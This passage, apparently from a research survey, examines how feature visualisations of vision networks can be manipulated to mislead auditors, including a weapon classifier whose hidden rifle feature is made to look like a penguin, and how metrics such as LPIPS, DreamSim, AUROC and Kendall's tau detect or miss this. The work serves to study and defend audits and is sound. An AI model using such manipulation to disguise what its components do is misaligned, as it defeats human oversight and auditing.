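The unaltered visualisation of the MNIST "zero" neuron had a CLIP similarity of 0.88 to the cross. The main alteration raised this to 0.93, and no altered version exceeded 0.96. Yet the penguin successfully planted in the large CLIP network also scored 0.88, which is about the average similarity between two visualisations of the same "tench" neuron in ResNet-50.

The probable reason is that CLIP learned from a huge variety of images. Compared with all of those, a white zero and a white cross on black backgrounds are almost the same kind of picture. We can describe this with a simple model. Suppose two embeddings of length 1 share a common component that makes up a fraction $c$ of their squared length, and let $r$ be the cosine similarity of what remains. Then

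$$\cos = c+(1-c)\,r \qquad\text{and so}\qquad r=\frac{\cos-c}{1-c}$$

If the unaltered picture and the target share only the common component, the score before manipulation estimates $c$. This gives $r$ = (0.93 − 0.88)/(1 − 0.88) = 0.42 for the MNIST cross and (0.69 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53) = 0.34 for the wolf spider neuron's Dalmatian. The raw score rose three times as much for the Dalmatian as for the cross, but after rescaling the cross is the better match. This agrees with the pictures, since the cross was a near copy and the Dalmatian was a jumble of parts.

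This estimate crudely assumes that a zero and a cross have only their background in common, when they may share more. A checker can estimate the common component better by averaging the embeddings of visualisations of all ten digits, and can then subtract this average from each embedding before computing the cosine.

### Deliberately fooling a distance

In all these cases, the measures gave misleading results without anyone attacking them. LPIPS, CLIP similarity and DreamSim are also open to attack because, like other neural networks, they are vulnerable to small, carefully chosen changes in an image.

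Kettunen and colleagues showed that LPIPS can rate very different images as close and nearly identical images as far apart. They measured the LPIPS distance between each of 30 photographs and a slightly noisy copy. They then altered each photograph to resemble a quite different one, without letting its LPIPS distance from the original exceed that of the noisy copy. The altered images looked completely different from the originals, and their pixel distance from them was on average 16.2 times that of the noisy copies. In the opposite test, tiny pixel changes raised the LPIPS distance to 3.12 times the average between different images in the collection. These figures are for LPIPS with VGG.

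DreamSim does no better. Ghazanfari and colleagues took 500 random ImageNet images and made a small change to each, chosen to move its embedding as far as possible. The average DreamSim distance between an image and its altered copy was about 0.6, where identical images have a distance of 0, although the two looked identical to a person. For each image, the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values was at most 1.0. Spread evenly over a colour image 224 pixels wide and high, that is about 0.0026 per value, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 levels.

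This would be harder to do with a feature visualisation. Ghazanfari and colleagues changed the pixels directly, but an auditor generates the visualisation, so a manipulator can influence it only through the network. The planted Dalmatian was still at an LPIPS distance of 0.59 from its target, which suggests that the manipulation was far less precise than such an attack requires. The attack is more plausible in the small networks, where the target reappeared almost exactly.

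A similarity score seems more likely to mislead by accident than because of a deliberate attack. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from a grey image and changed it until its CLIP embedding matched that of a chosen photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise, despite being optimised for a high similarity score. Feature visualisations are also made by optimising an image against a network, so they may contain patterns that affect a score but look meaningless to a person.

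### Random transformations and guarantees

In response, Kettunen and colleagues proposed E-LPIPS, which applies the same random transformation to both images before computing LPIPS and averages the result over many transformations. These include shifts, flips, and changes in colour, brightness and scale. E-LPIPS also uses more of the network's layers and randomly switches off a few activations. With E-LPIPS, the first attack could move images only 3.0 times as far as the noisy copy, down from 16.2. Each kind of transformation contributed to the improvement.

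E-LPIPS is about as accurate as LPIPS. When people had to choose which of two images was closer to a third, E-LPIPS predicted their choices with 69.16% accuracy, compared with 68.65% and 70.07% for the two versions of LPIPS. But E-LPIPS takes more computing time, since Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 evaluations for a precise distance. For a D2O based on 200 visualisations, applying the same 300 transformations to every image would require 60,000 passes through the network instead of 200, which is still practical on a modern graphics card.

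E-LPIPS doesn't solve the problem of moved parts. It applies the same shift or flip to both images, so a dog's eye that is misplaced in one image remains misplaced relative to the other.

LipSim, from Ghazanfari and colleagues, offers a mathematical guarantee. Its network $f$ is built so that its output never moves further than its input does, and every embedding has length 1. If $d$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity, then for any change $\delta$ to image $x$,

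$$|d(x+\delta,y)-d(x,y)|=|(f(x+\delta)-f(x))\cdot f(y)|\le\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The distance to any other image $y$ therefore can't change by more than the size of the change to $x$. For the distance between an image and its own altered copy, the identity linking cosine and squared distance gives a tighter limit of $\tfrac12\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. This limit is 0.005 for a change of size 0.1 and 0.5 for a change of size 1.0. The latter is not much below the shift of 0.6 that Ghazanfari and colleagues found for DreamSim, but LipSim's measured shift at size 1.0 was close to zero, far below its guaranteed limit.

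LipSim's guarantee comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, where it agreed with people's choices 85.58% of the time, compared with 96.16% for DreamSim. After changes of size 2.0, LipSim's agreement was 72.20% and DreamSim's was 0.93%. LipSim can guarantee its answer in far fewer cases, and the same version had a guaranteed score of only 11.18% for changes of size 108/255 (about 0.42). A stricter form of training raised this score to 23.46% but lowered agreement on unaltered images to 82.89%.

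For visualisations, LipSim's guarantee is useful only for tiny changes to a given picture. Two visualisations of the "tench" neuron differ by an average MSE of about 0.18. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, this corresponds to a change of size 165, so the guarantee only limits the distance to 165, which is uninformative because the distance never exceeds 2. LipSim can guarantee that an invisible pattern hasn't shifted a picture's score by much, but not that the score reflects what the picture shows.

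### Newer robust measures

Croce and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO on deliberately perturbed images so that small changes to an image would barely move its embedding. They then tuned both models on NIGHTS, the dataset of human judgments used to train DreamSim. The table shows how often each measure agreed with people on NIGHTS, before and after an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

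| Measure | Unaltered images (%) | After the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 |
| R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS trained on perturbed images | 71.6 | 16.2 |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1 | 32.8 |
| Robust DINO | 95.0 | 78.2 |
| Robust CLIP | 95.3 | 85.6 |

The robust networks were almost as accurate as DreamSim. Before tuning, robust training raised CLIP's agreement with people, from 87.2% to 90.6% in one version. Croce and colleagues suspect that it suppresses features that carry no meaning, and note that robust models rely more on shape than on texture. This reliance on shape could be a drawback for visualisations, where texture is sometimes the main clue, as with the fur neuron that seemed to detect dogs' heads.

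The robustness also varies between datasets. On BAPPS, which contains small image patches with distortions such as blur, the same attack cut robust CLIP's agreement from 74.9% to 30.2%. In a separate test that sorted images into safe and unsafe by their nearest neighbours, tuning on NIGHTS reduced the share of safe images that robust CLIP classified correctly from 88.6% to 78.4%.

Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), in *BiRQA*, study the narrower problem of judging how badly a distorted image differs from its original. The strongest attack they tried reduced ordinary LPIPS's rank correlation with human scores from 0.893 to 0.239. They retrained LPIPS with some unperturbed images in every batch as fixed points, and penalised it for ranking a perturbed image in the wrong order relative to them. The retrained version scored 0.860 without an attack and 0.532 with one. Their own measure,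 BiRQA, did somewhat better but was weaker on some geometric distortions. It learned from distorted copies of the same image, so there is little reason to expect it to work well on images of different subjects, such as a spider and a Dalmatian.

None of these measures was trained on human judgements of feature visualisations. *CLPIPS* (2026) argues that existing measures still don't fully reproduce judgements specific to a task or a user, and retrains LPIPS on people's rankings of AI-generated images. The same approach might work for feature visualisations, but someone would first have to collect rankings of them.

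### Measures related to the suspect network

In the penguin experiment, Bareeva and colleagues altered OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and measured its visualisations with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, a separate network from the same family. A pattern that strongly activates one may therefore also affect the other's embedding, even if a person can't see it. CLIP similarity to the target rose by 0.28, compared with 0.16 for the Dalmatian in ResNet-50, but nobody has measured how much of that difference, if any, comes from the shared family. Some of the rise is clearly genuine, because the picture shows a recognisable penguin.

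A second measure helps only if it doesn't share the first one's problem. DreamSim contains both CLIP and OpenCLIP, LipSim learned to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings, and the robust CLIP that Croce and colleagues tuned on NIGHTS started from OpenCLIP. If all three agree with CLIP similarity, that is weaker confirmation than agreement among independent measures. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine image-quality measures for perturbed images, because such measures can disagree and each can be attacked. The same caution applies to these nine, since they include LPIPS and a CLIP-based score whose backbones an audited network could share.

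For a suspect CLIP network, the robust DINO is a better second measure because it belongs to a different model family and was trained without captions. It can't replace label alignment because it has no text encoder. LPIPS with AlexNet is also unrelated to CLIP, but AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, as were the ResNet-50 and the vision transformer in these experiments. If CLIP similarity rises sharply but the DINO and LPIPS measures don't change, the auditor should look at the pictures before concluding anything from the CLIP score.

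## Checking the neuron's responses to real images

Image distances can show that the wolf spider neuron's visualisation is now a Dalmatian, but not whether the neuron now detects Dalmatians. Checking that requires running photographs through the network and recording how strongly each one activates the neuron.

### AUROC for the true concept and the planted one

AUROC requires photographs with labels that state whether they show a concept. Let $P$ be the photographs that show it and $N$ those that don't. Then

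$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{p\in P}\sum_{n\in N}\big[f(p)>f(n)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the photograph with the concept activates the neuron more, 0 if it activates it less and ½ for a tie. For example, suppose three photographs of wolf spiders produce activations of 9, 7 and 4, and four other photographs produce 5, 2, 1 and 0. The wolf spider photograph has the higher activation in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. The AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so doubling them all would not change it.

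An AUROC of 1.00 for the true concept is weaker evidence than it looks, because a neuron can respond more strongly to another concept and still score that high. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each class. If a wolf spider neuron now responds most to the 50 Dalmatians, then to the 50 wolf spiders, and less to everything else, each wolf spider photograph still ranks above 49,900 of the 49,950 photographs from other classes. The AUROC for wolf spiders is therefore 0.999, which rounds to 1.00.

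*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports a related weakness in AUROC. It compares 18 metrics for judging whether a verbal description fits a neuron, and tests whether each metric's score changes when the description's labels miss some relevant images or include extra ones. AUROC fails these tests, and the paper advises against relying on it alone. Correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC performed best overall. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, can be approximated by going down the ranking, noting at each wolf spider what share of the photographs so far are wolf spiders, and averaging those shares. In the Dalmatian example, the share rises from 1/51 at the first wolf spider, which comes 51st, to 50/100 at the last, which comes 100th, and the average is only 0.31.

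A checker who knows what the visualisation shows can also compute AUROC for that concept. In the example, the AUROC for Dalmatians would be 1.00, which would show that the dog picture is at least partly accurate.

### A concealed feature in a weapon detector

Bareeva and colleagues used both AUROCs in a case modelled on an audit. They built a classifier on CLIP ViT-L/14 to detect weapons in pictures, and trained it with labels that counted assault rifles as harmless. They found the "assault rifle" feature, a direction in CLIP's activations, by comparing the average activations for 27 clear pictures of rifles with those for 500 random ImageNet photographs.

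In their scenario, an auditor splits the network's activations into features, interprets each feature from its visualisation alone, and works out which features push the classifier towards "non-weapon". In the original network, the auditor would find that a rifle feature does this and discover the flaw. In the altered network, the same feature's visualisation shows a gentoo penguin, so its push towards "non-weapon" seems reasonable.

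| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity to the penguin picture | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| AUROC for "assault rifle" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC for "gentoo penguin" | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Assault rifles classified as non-weapons | 100% | 100% |
| Other weapons classified as weapons | 99.30% | 98.04% |

The rise in similarity shows that the planted picture appeared. The first AUROC shows that the feature still separates rifles from other pictures, and the last two rows show that the classifier kept its flaw and most of its accuracy.

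The AUROC for penguins most directly tests what the visualisation shows. A score of 0.62 means that a random penguin picture activates the feature more than a random other picture 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a feature unrelated to penguins. The test set contained 40 gentoo penguins, which gives a standard error of about 0.05 for a score near 0.5. The feature has therefore probably become slightly more responsive to penguins, but it is far from being a penguin detector, and an auditor who trusted the visualisation would be wrong about what the feature mainly does.

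### Overlap among the top photographs

The Jaccard overlap between a neuron's old and new top photographs is the number of photographs in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For two lists of 100 that share $s$ photographs, it is $s/(200-s)$. The rifle feature's overlap was 0.84, so about 91 of the 100 photographs stayed, and no gentoo penguin appeared among the new ones. The wolf spider neuron in ResNet-50 had an overlap of 0.56, so about 72 stayed.

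The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the wolf spider neuron responds less to spiders. The validation set has only 50 wolf spiders, so at least half of the top 100 images must show something else, and all 28 replacements could be among those. Class size therefore affects how to interpret the overlap. In CIFAR-10, each class has 1,000 test images, so hundreds of equally typical cat images may be candidates for the top 100, and small changes in activation can replace some with others without changing what the list shows.

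However, Bareeva and colleagues found that the top-ranked photograph for the altered wolf spider neuron was a replacement, the only Dalmatian in the top 100. An auditor who checked the synthetic dog against only that photograph would have seen a real dog and considered the visualisation confirmed. Checking the top nine photographs would have corrected this mistake, because their overall meaning had stayed the same.

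### Comparing the whole ranking

Kendall's tau takes in every photograph in the collection. It looks at all pairs of photographs and counts how many keep their order after the alteration ($C$) and how many switch ($D$). With $n$ photographs and no ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 if the order is unchanged, about 0 if the new order is unrelated to the old one, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. The share of pairs that switched order is $(1-\tau)/2$, so when $\tau$ is 0.5, a quarter of the pairs have switched.

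Tau can stay high even when all the top photographs change, because only a small share of the pairs include a top photograph. Suppose a collection has 10,000 photographs, and an alteration moves the top 100 to the very bottom without changing the order of the rest. Each of those 100 now ranks below the other 9,900, which reverses 990,000 of the almost 50 million pairs. The new top 100 contains none of the old top 100, but tau is still 0.96.

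Nanfack and colleagues saw this in their 2023 attacks on AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer. In one attack, goldfish became the top photographs for many channels, while tau averaged 0.654 over the layer. Some synthetic images also stayed close to the originals. One channel's synthetic image still suggested a cat detector, although most of its top photographs were goldfish. In that case, unusually, the synthetic image was a better guide than the photographs.

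A low tau can be misleading too. Suppose a neuron always ranks the 50 wolf spiders first, but an alteration randomly reshuffles the other 49,950 photographs, which barely activate it. The AUROC for wolf spiders stays at 1.00 and the top 50 are the same set, but tau falls to about 0.002. This is because the neuron hardly responds to either photograph in most pairs, and tau gives each of these pairs as much weight as a pair of a spider and a teapot. A checker can guard against this by also computing tau for only the upper part of the original ranking.

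### Measuring how far the meaning has moved

Neither the overlap nor tau takes account of what the photographs show. Replacing one wolf spider with another lowers the overlap as much as replacing it with a goldfish. Nanfack and colleagues therefore introduced CLIP-δ, which compares the top photographs by CLIP similarity. For channel $j$ in a layer of $N$ channels, it is

$$\text{CLIP-}\delta_j=\frac{\bar C_{j,j}^{\,\text{old,old}}-\bar C_{j,j}^{\,\text{old,new}}}{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\bar C_{j,i}^{\,\text{old,old}}}$$

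Here $\bar C_{j,j}^{\,\text{old,old}}$ is the average similarity among the channel's original top photographs, and $\bar C_{j,j}^{\,\text{old,new}}$ is the average similarity between its original and new top photographs. The denominator is the average similarity between the channel's original top photographs and those of the other channels. A higher CLIP-δ means a larger change in meaning.

For example, suppose the old photographs have an average similarity of 0.75 to one another, 0.60 to the new ones and 0.60 to those of other channels. CLIP-δ is then (0.75 − 0.60)/0.60 = 0.25. The new photographs are as unlike the old ones as another channel's photographs are, so 0.25 already represents a complete replacement. If the old photographs had an average similarity of only 0.62 to one another, the same replacement would give a CLIP-δ of only 0.03.

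CLIP-δ is therefore hard to compare between layers. Early layers respond to colours and edges, and photographs that share an edge may show unrelated things. When Nanfack and colleagues tried to remove the top photographs from different layers of AlexNet, the average CLIP-δ was 0.043 in the first convolutional layer and 0.249 in the fifth. Some of this difference reflects a real difference in how much the photographs changed. Tau was also higher in the first layer (0.682 against 0.530), and its photographs visibly changed less. But the formula would give a low value in the first layer even if every photograph had changed.

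### Two layers of AlexNet

ProxPulse, a 2024 attack, changed both the synthetic images and the top photographs of whole AlexNet layers. The table uses these measures to compare it with the earlier attack, which only removed the top photographs. All values are averages over the channels of a layer, and the third column is calculated from tau. The unaltered network's accuracy was about 56.5%.

| Layer and attack | Kendall's tau | Pairs that switched order | CLIP-δ | Accuracy |
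|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5, ProxPulse | 0.746 | 12.7% | 0.364 | 56.0% |
| conv4, ProxPulse | −0.276 | 63.8% | 0.282 | 55.7% |
| conv5, top photographs only | 0.530 | 23.5% | 0.249 | 56.2% |
| conv4, top photographs only | 0.548 | 22.6% | 0.205 | 56.2% |

In conv5, ProxPulse changed the meaning of the top photographs more than the earlier attack did, but disturbed their ranking less. Nanfack and colleagues take this as a sign that the channels' behaviour changed only slightly. In conv4, nearly two thirds of the pairs switched order, and they conclude that the channels' behaviour had probably changed. By CLIP-δ alone, conv5 would look worse than conv4, and accuracy is nearly the same for both.

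The negative tau is stronger evidence than a value near zero would be. Random reshuffling among weakly activating photographs could lower tau to about 0, but it wouldn't lower the average over a whole layer to −0.276. An average that low means that photographs that used to activate the channels weakly now tend to activate them more than those that used to activate them strongly. The same attack on an early layer of ResNet-50 gave a tau of −0.377, so the effect isn't limited to AlexNet.

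The conv4 experiment is therefore poor evidence that a visualisation can misrepresent an unchanged neuron. The new synthetic images might partly show what the channels now do. AUROC can't be computed for hidden channels because they have no class labels, and neither tau nor CLIP-δ shows whether the altered channels respond to the target's subject in ordinary photographs.

There is some separate evidence that the old function survived in conv5. Nanfack and colleagues rebuilt channel 37 as a circuit, a smaller network that keeps only the filters most important to the channel's activation. With all the parameters, the synthetic image showed the planted pattern. With 30% of them, it looked much like the original again, which suggests that the attack had added something minor to a mostly intact channel. This check doesn't require the original network, but the same paper presents a second attack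 designed to mislead this kind of circuit analysis.

### Functions that move to another neuron

If a neuron fails these checks, its function may have disappeared from the network or moved to another neuron, as in the whack-a-mole problem. The network's accuracy barely changes even if the function is lost completely. When Nanfack and colleagues silenced one AlexNet channel, accuracy fell by only 0.2%.

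To look for a move, they compared each channel's original top photographs with the new top photographs of every other channel in the layer. They took the best match and divided it by the best match that already existed in the original network:

$$\text{CLIP-W}_j=\frac{\max_{i\neq j}\bar C_{j,i}^{\,\text{old,new}}}{\max_{i\neq j}\bar C_{j,i}^{\,\text{old,old}}}$$

A value well above 1 means that another channel has come to resemble the old channel $j$. The division is necessary because many layers contain near-duplicate channels. After one attack, for instance, the new photographs of channel 163 resembled the old photographs of channel 193. Channel 90 had resembled channel 193 at least as closely before the attack, and CLIP-W was 0.991, so the resemblance was not evidence that channel 193's function had moved to channel 163.

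For all of Nanfack and colleagues' attacks on AlexNet's top photographs, the average CLIP-W was between 0.96 and 1.00. A second version of the metric replaces CLIP similarity with Kendall's tau, and its averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.30. They conclude that little had moved, but acknowledge that their metrics may be imperfect and that confirming the result would require inspecting every channel. Kendall's tau can be zero or negative, and if the correlation for a channel's best match in the original network is close to zero, the ratio can take almost any value. It is therefore safer to report the two correlations separately.

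A simpler approach is to match neurons directly. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) compares pairs of vision networks by finding each neuron's largest absolute correlation with any neuron in the other network, using activations on ImageNet's validation photographs. A checker could apply this to the original and altered versions of one network and note which neurons match. If the original wolf spider neuron has a correlation of 0.2 with the neuron in the same position in the altered network and 0.9 with another neuron in that layer, its function has moved. Because the measure ignores the sign, the checker should also confirm that the correlation is positive. This method would miss a function that is now spread over several neurons.

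One of the 2023 attacks shows why this search matters in an audit. Nanfack and colleagues altered 200 AlexNet neurons that respond to people, to make their top photographs look more balanced between men and women. On test images, the distributions of the neurons' activations for the two groups also moved much closer together. Yet the network's decisions remained biased. Its rates of recognising baseball players differed between the two groups by about 77 percentage points before the attack and 73 after it. An auditor who examined those neurons would have correctly found them fairer, but the network was evidently still getting information about gender from somewhere else.

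### How a network processes its own visualisations

A neuron can pass every check on real images while its visualisation remains uninformative, because the network may process visualisations and real images differently. Geirhos and colleagues found such a difference in an unmanipulated Inception-V1, which processed visualisations much like photographs of the wrong class through the first two thirds of its layers. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random, made ten visualisations for each class's output neuron and compared these with photographs using Spearman's rank correlation in 138 layers and sub-layers. They left out photographs that the network misclassified, since the neuron for their class hadn't responded properly to them.

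The largest layer has 802,816 values, so each correlation there took about a third of a second. Comparing every photograph with every other across all 1,000 classes would have taken around 1,800 years, so the experiment used ten classes and only a fraction of the possible pairs.

Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation led to the same conclusion, so the result doesn't depend on using ranks. A more serious objection is that any unusual image might score badly, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is different enough to lower the accuracy of standard networks by 10 to 15%. NINCO contains only classes that ImageNet lacks. In both, photographs of the same class were still processed much more alike than visualisations and ImageNet photographs were, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset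 therefore can't explain the result, but the experiment doesn't rule out that visualisations score badly because they are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

Only the last third of the network is useful for detecting manipulation, because in earlier layers a planted visualisation can't score much worse than an honest one. The experiment didn't include manipulated networks, so it doesn't show whether planted and honest visualisations score differently in the last third.

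### What the extremes can establish

The theorems by Geirhos and colleagues give the worst-case error when a user predicts $f(x)$ from a neuron's extremes. If the user guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations for every image, the error is never more than half the range. According to the first theorem, no strategy can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. A one-dimensional example shows why. Two functions can both rise from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, with one staying at 0 until $x=0.5$ before climbing steadily to 1, and the other climbing steadily to 1 by $x=0.5$ and staying there. The user sees the same extremes for both, but at $x=0.5$ the first function is 0 and the second is 1, so any single guess is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

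The same pair of functions proves the second theorem, that the user can't even be sure whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing more about the function often doesn't help. The first theorem also holds for functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, the unavoidable error drops from half the range to a quarter, but the second theorem still applies. The user can predict everything only in trivial cases, such as a constant function or a straight line with a single input.

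A limit on how steeply the function can change is more useful. Both functions in the example have a slope of 2. If the user knew that the slope never exceeded 1, the only possible function would be the straight line from 0 to 1. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples tend to change less steeply, so their visualisations might be more reliable. Still, Geirhos and colleagues made the units of one layer in a ResNet-50 trained this way show nearly identical visualisations, while accuracy fell only from 63.924% to 63.784%.

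It is still an open problem in the paper how often ordinary training produces a neuron whose extremes are misleading. In earlier experiments, people shown visualisations could predict better than chance which of two photographs activated a unit strongly. This is consistent with the theorems, because a strategy can succeed for one neuron and fail for another with the same extremes, and the user can't tell which neuron they have. On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them.

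### When the top photographs are planted too

The photographs that activate a neuron most are also extremes, but from a smaller set of images, so they have the same weakness. A manipulator can replace them too, as the AlexNet attacks show. Fresh photographs aren't a reliable defence. Nanfack and colleagues found that goldfish appeared among the top validation photographs, which the attack hadn't used, about as often as among the top training photographs.

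This objection makes any check limited to the first few photographs unreliable, but it applies much less to the rest of the ranking. A manipulator who wants to keep the neuron's function has to leave most of its responses unchanged, and the auditor can examine those responses. Bareeva and colleagues found that their alterations sometimes changed the very top of the ranking considerably, but sampling more broadly from the upper part often recovered the original concept.

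Random photographs from the whole collection are a poor substitute. Only one in a thousand ImageNet validation photographs shows a wolf spider, so a random hundred will usually contain none. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared neuron descriptions based on five examples spread over the top 20 with descriptions based on five random examples, and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations.

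| Type of neuron | Examples from the top 20 | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 |

The top examples won in every row, but the comparison favours them because the activations to be predicted also came from the top 20. It doesn't show which description would fit the rest of the ranking better.

A common compromise is to combine the photographs that activate the neuron most with random ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found that this also fails its tests. This is probably because a rare concept hardly ever appears among the random photographs, so the check misses photographs that show the concept but don't activate the neuron.

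It is better to sample some parts of the ranking more heavily and correct for this afterwards. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) does this with importance sampling to choose which images human raters see when they judge descriptions of neurons. Importance sampling cut the labelling about thirtyfold. Together with the paper's other methods, it reduced the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720.

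To apply a simple version to a suspect visualisation, an auditor could take 100 photographs at random from the top 1,000 in a collection of 50,000, and another 100 from the remaining 49,000. Each photograph in the first group represents 10 in the collection, and each in the second represents 490. The auditor labels whether each of the 200 photographs shows what the visualisation shows, then uses these weights to estimate the correlation between the labels and the activations. For the rifle feature, the label would be "penguin", and the correlation should be close to zero. A single penguin photograph in the second group would count as 490 penguin photographs, so a real audit would need more photographs from the lower ranks, or a third group from just below the top 1,000.

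The auditor can then repeat the labelling with whatever concept the photographs suggest, such as "rifle". This works only if the collection contains that concept. Bareeva and colleagues warn that their own check on top photographs relies on labelled test data and may work less well on images unlike those the network was trained on. If none of the auditor's photographs shows a rifle, the label "penguin" will still fail the test, but the auditor won't be able to tell from the sample what the feature detects.

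## Testing whether a metric tracks faithfulness

A perceptual distance can match human similarity judgements on photographs and still be useless for finding planted visualisations. Before relying on one in an audit, a checker needs evidence that it matches human judgements of similarity, that it still does so on synthetic visualisations, and that its value differs between faithful and unfaithful ones. The human judgements collected for LPIPS and DreamSim bear only on the first.

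### Forced choices between images

People struggle to put a consistent number on how alike two images are. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) therefore recommends relative comparisons, such as a forced-choice test, in which a person sees a reference image and two candidates and must say which candidate is closer to the reference. A metric can take the same test. For a reference $x$ and candidates $x_0$ and $x_1$, Ghazanfari and colleagues write its answer as

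$$h(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d(x,x_1)\le d(x,x_0)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The metric's agreement rate is the share of cases in which $h$ matches the human choice, and guessing gives 50%. Only the order of the two distances matters, so squaring every distance would leave the rate unchanged. Even perfect agreement therefore doesn't establish a distance above which two images count as different, so forced-choice data can't supply a threshold for an audit.

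LPIPS's weights come from training on BAPPS, a dataset of about 484,000 human judgements. In one test, as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes it, people compare a small reference patch with two distorted versions of it. The distortions include traditional ones, artefacts from neural networks and the output of real image-processing software. BAPPS also has a just-noticeable-difference test, in which people say whether a distorted patch looks the same as the reference. A good metric gives the smallest distances to the pairs that people most often call the same. This second test is closer to checking whether an alteration has visibly changed a visualisation.

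DreamSim's dataset, NIGHTS, also consists of forced choices, but between two variations of a reference image rather than two damaged patches. DreamSim matches human choices about 96% of the time on NIGHTS, while Kettunen and colleagues measured roughly 70% for LPIPS on BAPPS. This gap exaggerates DreamSim's advantage because the datasets differ in difficulty. The robust CLIP from Croce and colleagues scored about 20 percentage points higher on NIGHTS than on BAPPS. Fu and colleagues also tuned DreamSim on NIGHTS, which gives it an advantage there.

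Disagreement among people also limits the score. If they split 70 to 30 on every choice, a metric that always picks the majority answer matches only 70% of individual answers. An agreement rate of 70% may therefore be close to the best possible or well short of it, depending on how much people agree with one another.

Some evidence also comes from generated images. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) asked people whether a generated scene was the same as the original photograph. A low DreamSim distance predicted the answer "same", but PSNR, which is MSE on a logarithmic scale, did not predict people's answers. However, these scenes were meant to look like photographs, and feature visualisations hardly ever do.

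### A comparison on textures

Feature visualisations are full of repeated texture, so a study of textures is more relevant than one of scenes. In *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, Zhao and Simoncelli (2026) compared DreamSim, LPIPS and DISTS, a metric designed to combine structure and texture. They cut random crops from large photographs of nine textures, such as grass, pebbles and cloth, and generated new images of each texture in three ways. They reasoned that a good metric should put two real crops closer together than a real crop and a generated image. They averaged the distances over 10,000 pairs for each comparison.

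| Metric | Textures for which two real crops were closest | Pebbles: two real crops | Pebbles: real crop and closest generated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 7 of 9 | 0.176 | 0.224 |
| DISTS | 4 of 9 | 0.245 | 0.268 |
| LPIPS | 0 of 9 | 0.436 | 0.429 |

LPIPS failed on every texture, although often by a small margin. This is probably because it is sensitive to arrangement, and two crops of a pebble beach have their pebbles in different places.

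The study has two limitations. Zhao and Simoncelli assumed the human answer instead of collecting it, which is reasonable where the generated textures are visibly flawed but less so where they are nearly perfect. The table also compares averages, and single pairs are far less reliable. For grass, the DreamSim distance was 0.198 ± 0.060 between real crops and 0.268 ± 0.058 for the closest generated set. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, a random pair of real crops is closer only about 80% of the time. For a texture of stars, where the averages were 0.101 and 0.122, the figure is about 65%. Anyone using DreamSim to check visualisations should therefore average over many runs.

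Zhao and Simoncelli also describe a more demanding way to compare two models of texture. They generated images that matched an original by one model's statistics but differed from it as much as possible by the other's, then checked which model had failed to capture an obvious difference. The same method could be applied to two distances to find the images on which they disagree most, and people could judge only those.

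### How far judges differ

An agreement rate averages over people who may judge similarity by different features, such as colour or the object shown. *CLPIPS* criticises LPIPS for using one scale for everybody. In its experiment, 20 people each tried to recreate ten target images with an image generator. They took ten rounds per target, then ranked the ten results by similarity to the target. Refitting the weights that combine LPIPS's layers brought the metric closer to these rankings.

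The experiment can't show how much the judges differed, however. The fitting pooled everyone's rankings, and participants apparently ranked images they had generated themselves, so two people's rankings may differ because they ranked different images. Measuring how much judges differ requires several people to judge the same images.

Part of the disagreement may come from the question people are asked. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* tells people which aspect to compare, such as lighting, object pose or background. For visualisations, "Which of these shows the same kind of thing?" is a better question than "Which is closer?", because a checker cares little whether two pictures of a Dalmatian share a background.

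### What people can predict from a visualisation

Researchers have also tested whether seeing feature visualisations helps people predict what a neuron will do. This test comes closer to measuring faithfulness than asking people how alike two visualisations look.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on the hidden layers of Inception-V1. Participants saw images that activated a channel strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. In the first experiment, with ten participants, they chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones. Without example images, they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with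 natural images than with synthetic ones.

A second experiment with 23 participants varied what people saw.

| Images shown | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with natural images |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

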